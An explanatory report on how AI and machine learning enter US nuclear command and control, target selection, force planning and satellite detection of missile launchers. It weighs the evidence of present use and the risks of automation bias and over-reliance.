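# AI in nuclear command, control and force planning: present uses and the risks of over-reliance

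## What do nuclear command and force planning involve?

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. It includes watching for an attack, writing war plans, deciding whether to use the weapons, transmitting the order and maintaining the forces day to day. The United States has relied on computers for parts of this work since the 1950s, when the SAGE network connected early warning with the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Nuclear-armed states are now adding, or preparing to add, machine learning, which is software that engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules.

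In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Most present and proposed uses of artificial intelligence (AI) come earlier, in the analysis a leader receives about what satellite photographs show, which targets matter and what a strike would achieve.

### The five functions and the system behind them

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, sets out the official definitions and warns that they describe only part of what goes into a nuclear decision. The everyday tasks in the table are examples.

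| Function | What it covers | An everyday task |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Choosing which missile comes out of service for repair this month |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Reworking a planned strike after a target moves |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Checking whether new construction at a foreign missile base matters |
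| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on the use of nuclear weapons | Rehearsing the conference in which advisers brief the president |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, to stop, or to destroy or disable weapons | Sending a practice message to submarines and missile crews |

The means of doing all this are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and include sensors, command posts, communication links, procedures and people. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile. The main command centre is in the Pentagon, with another in Nebraska, and two types of aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the centres on the ground. Telephone lines,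 undersea cables, radios and satellites connect the parts. Cortino and Murphy describe a patchwork that grew over decades under the requirement that a president's order must always get through and that no weapon may ever go off without one.

The formal boundary of NC3 leaves out many systems that can affect nuclear decisions. Shanahan points to the very large number of conventional sensors, networks and intelligence systems that feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise. An image-recognition program that the military bought for conventional operations can therefore affect a nuclear plan without counting as a nuclear system.

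### Who decides

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Department of Defense restated it in 2024. The president may ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

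In an emergency, the president would join a call with the defense secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and other commanders, who would describe the situation and explain the options. A military aide always stays near the president with a case called the "football" that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president could pick one of these plans or, if time allowed, ask for an alternative, but some analysts estimate that a missile attack would leave less than ten minutes to decide.

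The alternative would come from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command that plans nuclear operations and would carry them out. It is headquartered at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska and has a staff of 41,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the command. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll since December 2025, sets planning requirements for the nuclear forces and NC3. He also advises the president, so the same organisation prepares the options and helps to explain them.

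### From a satellite image to an option

Suppose that a satellite photographs a foreign missile base, and the picture shows a new bunker.

The picture goes to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite imagery for the US government. The agency runs image-recognition models called NGA Maven. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, they direct analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Maven is in service, but its use on nuclear bases is an inference. If it is used there, machine learning already affects whether anyone looks closely at the bunker.

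Some of the agency's products are produced without a human analyst. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that in 2025 the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a label for these products that reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label distinguishes them from products that a machine only distributed. Whitworth wanted commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the president to know what they were reading, and added that targeting and warning may still need a human to double-check.

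An analyst who thinks the bunker is important creates a record of it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps such records on foreign forces and facilities in a database called MIDB. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the database was more than 20 years old and relied heavily on people to update it by hand. Hundreds of other tools for intelligence, planning and operations connect to it, so a mistaken entry can spread widely. DIA has been building a replacement, MARS, to take in data automatically and track military units as they move. MARS was still an experimental demonstration when GAO examined it. AFCEA's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*, an article from a military electronics association, describes MARS as a cloud system that uses AI and machine learning.

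STRATCOM and the regional commands then decide whether to nominate the bunker as a target. If they select it, DIA's structural engineers build a model of it and estimate how it would respond to nuclear explosions of different sizes. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, explains that the models range from very simple ones to detailed simulations and that all rest on simplifying assumptions. The modelling produces a "vulnerability number", which goes into DIA's target database. Planners can then work with this number instead of the photograph.

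Planners next compare the number with the explosive power and accuracy of the available weapons. They choose an aim point, sometimes one where a single weapon can damage several targets, and calculate damage expectancy, the probability that an assigned weapon destroys its target. In force planning, they then work out which weapons the plan would need, how many, and what routes they would take. They must account for how quickly each weapon can be ready, how long it takes to arrive, which countries it would fly over and whether one strike would interfere with another.

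STRATCOM does much of this with a planning system called ISPAN. Newell, in *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software*, counts 17 applications from five contractors and says that the system "develops employment options for national leadership". AFCEA's *Collaboration Enables Strategic Missions* adds that ISPAN generates courses of action with estimates of success, collateral damage, resources and time. Software was generating options for commanders well before the current interest in AI. The Air Force began a major modernisation of STRATCOM's planning software in 2012, five years before the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to imagery.

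The president finally receives a briefing on how likely each option is to achieve its objectives, along with its diplomatic, legal and military implications. By then, the bunker is a small part of a larger estimate. Most of the planning happens in peacetime, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Operations* (2019) calls for planners to prepare options before a crisis and adapt them when one comes. This leaves time to find mistakes, but an undetected mistake can stay in a plan until a president has to consider using it.

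### Three kinds of software

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or formal decision procedures. In the same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since Mishra and Reiner include the rule-based programs that identify missile launches, which many engineers would call ordinary software. Definitions do not explain all of it, because Mishra and Reiner also quote STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress about "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), a plan that is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim.

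Fixed-rule software follows instructions that people wrote. A warning program might raise an alert whenever a heat source exceeds a set brightness and follows a certain kind of path. The same input gives the same output, and when an alert is false, an engineer can find the rule that caused it. Mishra and Reiner report that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could see, predict and verify.

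A narrow machine learning model learns one task from examples. To build a detector for missile launchers, engineers gather thousands of photographs in which people have marked the launchers. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the marks. The model then scores new photographs by how closely they resemble the examples. It cannot apply what it has learned to a different task, and it often needs retraining when its surroundings change.

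A language model is trained on very large amounts of text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions. It can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about them, draft plans and write programs, so it can be used in almost any office job involved in turning intelligence images into military options.

Learned models are harder to inspect because no engineer wrote the rule that produced a given answer. The answer comes from a great many parameters acting together, and no single parameter states a rule such as "netting plus tyre tracks means launcher". DIA says it puts the AI it uses through a "quality assurance framework" to make sure it is "explainable", according to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026). Explainability is much harder to achieve with a neural network than with a list of rules. A language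 model will readily generate an explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

Testing these systems is also difficult. If a launcher detector scores well on 10,000 test photographs, it can handle similar photographs, but the score is weak evidence of how it will perform on a new type of launcher or against an adversary who has studied how to fool it. This problem is especially hard for nuclear planners because the cases they care about most, such as the start of a nuclear war, have hardly ever occurred, so there are too few examples to test on. With language models, even marking the answers is hard, because the possible questions are endless, a small change of wording can alter the reply, and a strategic assessment seldom has one correct answer to check it against.

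Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Newer models are considerably more capable, which weakens his objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity. Older software is also hard to test. ISPAN's 17 applications have to work together, and Newell explains that the Air Force could not test them thoroughly without real, classified data. When a test failed, the engineers could at least go back to written rules.

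### Automation bias, deskilling and over-reliance

Three terms describe what can go wrong when people use such systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Over-reliance is depending on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies.

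Suppose software that counts missile launchers in satellite photographs reports none in a picture where one is hidden under netting. An analyst with twenty years' experience glances at the picture, agrees and moves on, although a second look would have revealed the launcher. The analyst had the skill to catch the error but trusted the software, a tendency called automation bias. Shanahan expects this tendency to be most dangerous in a crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress.

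The software could be right every day for five years while the older analysts stop counting for themselves and the recruits never learn how. The team would then have lost a skill even though every one of its reports was correct, and it might not discover the loss until the software broke down or the other side changed its camouflage.

Whether a team relies too much on the software depends on the setting. Suppose the software finds 95 of every 100 launchers in open desert but only 60 in snow-covered forest. Skipping the second look may be a sensible use of the team's time in the desert, but it is over-reliance in the forest. This can happen even when the analysts aren't complacent, for example if a manager cuts the night shift and leaves no one to take the second look.

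### If a person always decides, why does the analysis matter?

One can reasonably argue that it matters little whether a person or a machine did the analysis. Presidents don't work out the strength of a bunker themselves. They already depend on thousands of people they will never meet and on software that few of their advisers could explain. Human analysts make mistakes, and a system that analyzed more images with fewer errors would give the president a better basis for the decision. Despite his worries, Shanahan notes that many scholars expect AI to bring some stability through better early warning.

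The opposing argument is that the president chooses among options that others have prepared, using a description that others have supplied. The president can say no, but that power doesn't help the president notice that the description is false. Shanahan warns that leaders may not even know AI played a part, because it can enter through intelligence systems outside NC3. He wants explicit disclosure of any generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. NGA's label does something similar for imagery. But a label helps the president only if everyone who handles the information passes the label on, and a vulnerability number has no obvious place for one.

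When a human analyst reports a launcher, a colleague can ask what in the image indicated a launcher and dispute the answer. Someone must still be able to examine the image and disagree if a model makes the report. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person has the skill, time and inclination to find the machine's mistakes.

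## How does machine learning enter nuclear targeting and force planning?

A US nuclear war plan starts with the president's written guidance and ends as a set of options in a briefing book. Machine learning could help with every step in between, but how much it is already used is mostly secret. Herbert Lin wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the public did not know how any country used AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. STRATCOM has since said a little more, mainly about logistics.

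### Guidance and target lists

The president's guidance sets out the purposes of nuclear weapons and the limits on their use. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into instructions for planners, including how much damage a plan must be able to do. A language model could point out conflicts between a draft plan and these instructions, which a person could confirm by reading the two passages. Using a model to help write the guidance would be riskier. Lin argues that AI is best suited to tasks whose results people can check against a known truth, and poorly suited to subjective judgements such as working out another country's intentions.

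Intelligence agencies and U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) then decide which places matter for the president's aims. This is the step where machine learning comes closest to documented use, through the Maven models of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). But it is still an inference that these models contribute to nuclear target lists, and NGA's use of Maven does not establish that STRATCOM's nuclear planners use it themselves.

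Software could also tidy the target database, for example by merging two records of the same bunker, but using it to rank targets would matter far more. A model trained on the targets that planners nominated over the past twenty years would give high scores to places that resemble those targets. It would therefore reproduce the planners' habits, including any mistakes, and may give a low score to a kind of facility that they never had to consider.

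Planners working in peacetime could spend weeks checking a model's suggestions. Lin considers this much safer than using AI to select targets in real time, when people can't review the output properly. STRATCOM's planning software, ISPAN, has to support both kinds of work. Welsh (2014), in *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*, describes it as a program for "deliberate and crisis nuclear scenarios".

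### Aim points

Planners next choose where each weapon should explode, and sometimes move that point to spare a nearby town. Their more detailed physical models can be slow to run.

When a simulation is slow, engineers in many fields run it thousands of times and train a machine learning model to predict its results. The trained model, called a surrogate, produces a result in a fraction of a second. Using surrogates to choose nuclear aim points is possible but not documented. It could let a planner compare thousands of aim points instead of a few dozen. But a surrogate, like other learned models, can fail on cases unlike those it was trained on. For example, it may give a precise but badly wrong result for a bunker in an unusual kind of rock.

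### How many weapons does a target need?

To decide how many weapons to assign to a target, planners calculate damage expectancy:

**Damage expectancy = pre-launch survival × weapon reliability × penetration of defences × damage on arrival**

Pre-launch survival is the probability that an enemy attack does not destroy the weapon before launch. Reliability is the probability that the missile and warhead work. Penetration is the probability that the weapon gets past the enemy's defences. Damage on arrival is the probability that a working weapon does the required damage once it reaches the target. It depends on the weapon's explosive power and accuracy and on the strength of the target.

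Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.73, so one weapon has a 27% chance of failing. The chance that both of two weapons fail is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 0.07, which gives a combined damage expectancy of 0.93. If the plan requires 0.9, two weapons are enough.

Suppose a machine learning model analyses the enemy's air and missile defences and lowers the estimated probability that a weapon penetrates them from 0.95 to 0.8. One weapon then has about a 0.62 chance of destroying the target and two have about a 0.85 chance, so the planner needs a third. For a list of 100 such targets, the requirement rises from 200 weapons to 300.

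The number of weapons needed per target changes in whole steps. Two are enough until the estimated probability of penetration falls below about 0.89. A model that lowered the estimate from 0.95 to 0.9 would not change the requirement, but a further drop to 0.88 would add a weapon for every target. A planner who sees only the final number of weapons can't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold.

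The calculation for several weapons also assumes that each one succeeds or fails independently. A penetration estimate of 0.8 could mean that the defences shoot down one missile in five, or that there is a one-in-five chance that they can stop every missile of this type. If the planner assigns one missile, its chance of getting through is 80% in both cases. If the planner assigns three, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99% in the first case but still 80% in the second.

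| Penetration estimate | One weapon | Two weapons | Three weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, each missile independent | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.8, each missile independent | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.8, the defences stop every missile or none | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

In the last row, no number of missiles can raise damage expectancy above 0.8. Planners can guard against this by assigning different types of weapon to the same target, such as a ballistic missile and an aircraft bomb. This works less well if one model supplied the estimates for both, since a single flaw could make both wrong. An error about the target itself is worse. If the bunker is a decoy, every weapon aimed at it is wasted, and none of the four probabilities covers that possibility.

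The value of machine learning in targeting and force planning depends on the data behind each estimate. Engineers can estimate a missile's reliability from flight tests and records of faulty parts. But US nuclear missiles have never faced Russian or Chinese defences in a war, so a model that estimates whether they would get through would have to be trained largely on simulations, and it would absorb their assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop with 30 specialists, records that participants said AI would need a great deal of data to improve war planning, and that the data should come from observed facts instead of theory. They placed planning and targeting among the higher-risk uses.

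Planners must also divide a limited number of weapons among the targets. With 20 different weapons and 10 targets, there are already 10²⁰ possible assignments, so the task needs a computer. Conventional optimisation programs can search for a good assignment without machine learning. A learned model could speed up the search, but it could have a larger effect by supplying the probabilities that the search uses as fixed inputs.

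### Routes, timing and finished options

A ballistic missile has little choice of path after launch, but a cruise missile or bomber can fly around radars and behind hills. One way to plan such a route is to divide the map into squares and estimate the probability of detection in each. The chance of completing the route undetected is the product of the chances of avoiding detection in each square along it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path program, like the one in a car's navigation system, can find the safest route.

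Machine learning could estimate the risk in each square from terrain, weather and past radar signals. Lin says AI may well help plan cruise missile flight paths. He generally prefers using AI for optimisation, where people can measure the outcome, to using it to recommend courses of action. Flight paths only partly meet this condition, because planners can check a route's length and fuel use exactly but may not learn whether they were right about a radar until an aircraft flies past it.

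Planners then coordinate the arrival times so that one explosion does not destroy another incoming weapon, and combine the strikes into options for the president. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI to change this step considerably. In their example, a warning system detects a missile launch and other software works out where the missile is going. AI tools then re-rank the targets and revise the strike options as new information arrives. Under the older method, planners prepared options around fixed flight profiles and supply arrangements.

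Saltini and colleagues base this expectation partly on the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The phrase is weak evidence for machine learning, because planners can adapt a plan quickly with conventional software, and Welsh reported that by 2014 ISPAN already had a subsystem with "Global Adaptive Planning" in its name.

A language model could also write the description of each option, and its wording would influence the president's choice even if all the numbers came from other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop called for more psychological research on how people react to how options are framed and arranged, with and without AI analysis.

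### What STRATCOM says it does

STRATCOM has become more direct about AI in its annual statements to Congress. According to Saltini and colleagues, its 2025 statement was the first with a section on NC3 and AI. In it, General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, called AI "central" to modernising NC3. Cotton also promised, as quoted by Shanahan, that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with AI remaining subordinate to human authority. The March 2026 statement called AI and machine learning "integral" to STRATCOM's mission.

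That wording suggests that the command now uses AI, whereas the 2025 statement had largely described plans. It does not specify the uses. A program that schedules aircraft repairs, for example, could be integral to the mission without playing any part in targeting.

Admiral Correll gave more detail in June 2026, in a joint interview with General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, which moves troops, fuel and equipment around the world. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI* reports that both commands were increasingly using AI and machine learning to speed up planning for "routing and asset management". This is evidence of operational use, but the headline overstates it, because the article is about options for logistics and supply. Reed used the words "faster and sooner" to describe how his command prepares options for Correll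 to consider. He also gave the clearest example, predicting when weather or rough seas would slow a movement.

Logistics affects nuclear operations. A bomber may need a tanker aircraft in the right place, and if the tanker can't get there, the bomber's mission is no longer an option. So a routing model could narrow the president's choices without selecting any targets. But neither commander described using AI to choose targets, set aim points or calculate damage. Correll said that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about technology for its nuclear capabilities and would keep a human in the loop for decisions.

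Other officials have described wider ambitions. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions, help orders reach their destination and assist with intelligence, maintenance and logistics. They also said humans would be in "or at least on the loop". A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop supervises the system and can step in.

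### Contracts and job advertisements

The largest contract in the public debate probably has little to do with choosing nuclear targets. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal and cites this contract, a $200 million Air Force agreement with Rhombus Power, which sells AI for "strategic decision making". Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*, an entry in a database of government contracts, confirms the contract, dates it to September 2020 and records $146 million in spending commitments against the $200 million ceiling.

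The office of the Air Force's Deputy Chief of Staff for Strategic Plans and Programs, which works on the service's long-term plans and budget, awarded the Rhombus contract. In Federal News Network's *New decision advantage tool will change how Air Force makes investment decisions* (2023), Joe McDade, a senior official in that office, says the service had been making investment decisions with spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides. The new tool would show leaders how an investment affected readiness, the number of available aircraft and the choice of bases. *Quantitative Augmentation of Enterprise-Level Decision Making*, from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, also describes the Rhombus platform as a tool for budgeting and other large planning decisions, including force structure.

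Force structure means the forces that a service buys and keeps. The Air Force owns bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, so the tool could affect how many it has, although this is an inference. Deciding how many bombers to buy is different from deciding which targets they would attack. The word "strategic" can make the two harder to distinguish, because the military uses it for both long-term planning and nuclear weapons.

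Rhombus has other work closer to nuclear intelligence. The New Republic cites a report that the company tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. It also reports that a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate. This figure is weak evidence of how well the product would work in nuclear planning unless we know what it predicted. It is easy to predict that a quiet base will stay quiet, and a high score on such cases could hide failures on the rare ones that matter.

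Job advertisements give better clues about STRATCOM itself. The New Republic found General Dynamics seeking an AI engineer to simplify command and control there, and Lockheed Martin seeking an AI researcher to work on the nuclear deterrence mission at the command's headquarters. The job closest to force planning was at DEFCON AI, which wanted an expert on STRATCOM's programs to help build simulations of its forces and planning methods. The magazine also found an advertisement concerning mission planning for the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that now carries only conventional warheads. These advertisements are evidence of planned work, since a company can advertise a job long before it has a working product or permission to connect one to a nuclear system.

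Wingbrace (2025), a defence contractor, announced a five-year, $67 million Air Force award for a "Decision Intelligence Platform for the NC3 Enterprise". The company will use AI to analyse and develop the Air Force's NC3 system itself, which could help engineers decide, for example, which radio to replace first. This work does not involve selecting targets, so a contract with "NC3" in its title may not involve war planning.

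### How far has integration gone?

A Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded in February 2025 that AI was already part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Both were describing roughly the same systems, and they differed mostly because they used different definitions.

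The workshop's account and a background paper for the workshop, by Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, differ over what counts as AI. According to the workshop's account, the United States was using fixed-rule software, which the account calls "classic AI", in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to combine data from several command centres and warn of an attack. The country was probably exploring machine learning as well, and its plans for generative AI were unclear. Wolfsthal and Stephenson use "AI" in this context mainly for systems that learn from data. By that definition, much of what the workshop counted as AI was ordinary software. The different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because Wolfsthal and Stephenson also write that the military has used narrow AI tools for years in signals intelligence and early warning, partly within NC3.

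They also draw the boundary of NC3 differently. Shanahan's claim covers only NC3 systems and formal decision procedures, and he calls indirect integration through neighbouring systems "all but certain". NGA's image-recognition models therefore fall outside his claim even if their results reach a nuclear target list. The transport command's routing tools probably fall outside it too. Planning is especially hard to place because US doctrine counts it as part of nuclear command and control, but it depends on databases, networks and logistics that also serve conventional forces. An analyst who traces information from a satellite to the president will find much more AI than one who examines only systems labelled nuclear.

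Lin says only that the public doesn't know the specific uses, which is compatible with either view. He points out that staff in nuclear organisations almost certainly use autocomplete when writing reports, which is technically a use of AI but an uncontroversial one.

Saltini and colleagues go further and consider it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already being integrated. Besides STRATCOM's statements, they cite agreements that let researchers at US nuclear weapons laboratories test OpenAI's models, and a classified project to evaluate Anthropic's Claude. The agreements and the project show that the nuclear weapons establishment is interested in language models, but not that one has entered NC3 or war planning. The laboratories design and maintain warheads, while STRATCOM plans how to use them, and the Claude project was meant to measure the model's capabilities and risks.

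In the most recent assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continued, including cybersecurity for NC3. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in its recent campaign against Iran. These priorities are consistent with STRATCOM's statements if most of the command's AI is in logistics and other shared work. They also mean that AI is spreading fastest in the kinds of analysis that nuclear planners borrow from the rest of the military.

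STRATCOM's 2026 statement is even harder to reconcile with Shanahan's claim than its 2025 statement was. The remaining uncertainty is about classified software, including whether any of the 17 applications Newell counted in ISPAN now uses a learned model to rank targets or estimate the strength of enemy defences.

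## How does machine learning find nuclear forces in satellite imagery?

Planners can't aim at a missile launcher until someone has found it, and satellites take far more pictures than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS. The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs US spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites in two years. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) expects its intake of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, as its director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (2026). NGA therefore has software scan the pictures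 before people do.

### From labelled pictures to an alert

To build a launcher detector, people first label old satellite pictures by drawing boxes around every launcher and around things that resemble one, such as fuel tankers. This takes so much labour that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sought bids for a $700 million labelling contract, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. Engineers train the detector on most of the labelled pictures and test it on the rest, which ideally show places that don't appear in the training pictures.

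A satellite picture is too big to process in one piece, so a program cuts it into tiles. If each pixel spans half a metre of ground, a tile of 128 by 128 pixels covers a square 64 metres across, and a 20-metre launcher is about 40 pixels long. The tiles usually overlap, so a launcher cut off by the edge of one tile appears whole in another.

The detector gives each possible launcher a confidence score between 0 and 1, and anything above a chosen threshold becomes an alert. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the object is a launcher only if engineers have checked that alerts with this score are right nine times out of ten.

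An analyst then examines the alert. In the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a yellow box marks the object on the screen and the analyst confirms or rejects the label. Older pictures of the same place help, because an object labeled as a launcher that has not moved for two years may be a wreck or a dummy. Software can also compare the pictures. CSIS cites a former technical chief of Maven at NGA as saying that language models could find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

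Ordinary optical satellites cannot photograph the ground through cloud or at night. Radar satellites work in both conditions because they send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes, but their images are harder to read. Metal objects appear as clusters of bright points, and the same lorry can look quite different from two angles. Engineers usually have to label a separate set of radar images and train the model on those. Comparing two radar passes along the same orbit can also reveal ground that a heavy vehicle has disturbed, even after the vehicle has left.

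### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

Missile silos are relatively easy to find because they stay in one place and take months to build, and the construction leaves roads, fences and heaps of soil. A searcher who misses a silo one week can look again the next. Silos protect missiles more with concrete than with secrecy, although a picture of a closed silo can't show whether there is a missile inside.

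A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries a missile and raises it to fire. A good detector can find one in the open, but the launcher may spend most of its time in a garage or tunnel, and any sighting soon goes out of date. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres. That is an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, although roads and steep ground would narrow the search.

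Satellites can photograph submarines in port, and counting those at the pier shows how many are away, but neither visible light nor radar reaches a submarine at patrol depth. Navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines at sea. Machine learning may help separate a submarine's noise from that of ships and whales, but this requires different data and models, so success with satellite images is not evidence that it works.

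### Twenty launchers in 100,000 tiles

Launchers are so rare that most of a good detector's alerts can be false. Suppose 20 out of 100,000 image tiles contain a launcher, and the detector finds 95% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the other tiles. It gives 19 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 50 is real.

Checking only the alerts still saves an analyst a great deal of time. At 30 seconds a tile, it would take 8.5 hours, compared with about 830 hours to check every tile. The risk is that someone treats an alert as a finding without checking it.

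Engineers can cut the false alerts by raising the threshold. Suppose the detector now flags one empty tile in 1,000 but finds only 80% of the launchers. It would produce 100 false alerts instead of 1,000, but miss four launchers instead of one.

They can also check each alert with a second sensor. Suppose a radar satellite's detector recognises 90% of launchers and wrongly accepts 5% of everything else. If an alert counts only when both detectors agree, about 17 launchers and 50 false alerts remain, assuming the detectors' errors are unrelated. But if half of the original false alerts come from long lorries that both detectors mistake for launchers, more than 500 false alerts remain.

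| Rule for an alert | Launchers found, out of 20 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optical detector | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| Optical and radar must agree | 17 | 50 | 25% |
| Same, but half the false alerts fool both | 17 | 525 | 3% |
| Either optical or radar is enough | 20 | 5,950 | 0.3% |

In the last row, a searcher who can't risk missing anything runs both detectors on every tile and follows up every alert from either. Requiring both detectors to agree can also discard a true alert when the target moves, for example if a launcher has left by the time the radar satellite passes an hour later.

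The number of false alerts also grows with the area searched. If each tile is 64 metres across, 100,000 tiles cover about 410 square kilometres. Searching 90,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Portugal, would take 22 million tiles, and a 1% error rate would produce about 220,000 false alerts.

### Published tests

In an early public test, Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri used a detector to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites, which defend against aircraft. A follow-up paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), reports that the detector reduced the area people had to examine 660-fold, to about 135 square kilometres. People checked its roughly 2,100 candidate locations in 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than a search by eye, and the study found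 two newer sites.

The area had only 16 known sites, so about 99% of the candidates were false. The method worked because people took an average of only 1.2 seconds to reject each one. Air-defence sites are quick to check because they are large and fixed and have a recognisable layout, but a single launcher under trees would take much longer.

The follow-up tried to make more use of that layout. Its detectors searched separately for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of vehicles, and a program combined detections that lay close together. A patch of bare concrete may resemble a missile site, but it is less likely to also have launch pads and vehicles. The training pictures came from Chinese sites outside the search area, so the detectors couldn't succeed by memorising that area.

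*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes another system from the same year, which searched 119,000 square kilometres in two hours and detected 3,200 gas and oil wells. Searching high-resolution imagery of Crimea for aircraft took 12 hours. Doubling the number of processors doubled the speed, so a state can search faster by buying more of them. The system's models found over 90% of the objects they looked for, but that figure doesn't account for false alerts, and nobody was trying to hide the wells.

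These tests are old for machine learning, and current detectors are probably better. Newer public evidence comes mainly from military users and measures speed and scale more than accuracy.

### What NGA says about Maven

The Pentagon uses two systems called Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery work of the first, NGA Maven, in January 2023. Palantir supplies the second, Maven Smart System, which shows detections on a map with other intelligence and helps commanders choose how to strike.

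In March 2026, NGA's deputy director told Congress that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users (Markham, 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*). It had 20,000 in May 2025, according to a speech by Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the director, published by NGA as *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Maven Smart System has grown faster. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. Some people may use both systems and be included in both counts.

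Markham also told Congress that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work, and that military commands report finding objects of interest up to 80% faster "in some cases". Markham didn't tell Congress what the objects were or how often the detections were right. Whitworth had also cited 80% in 2025, but for a cut in the time the models take to run.

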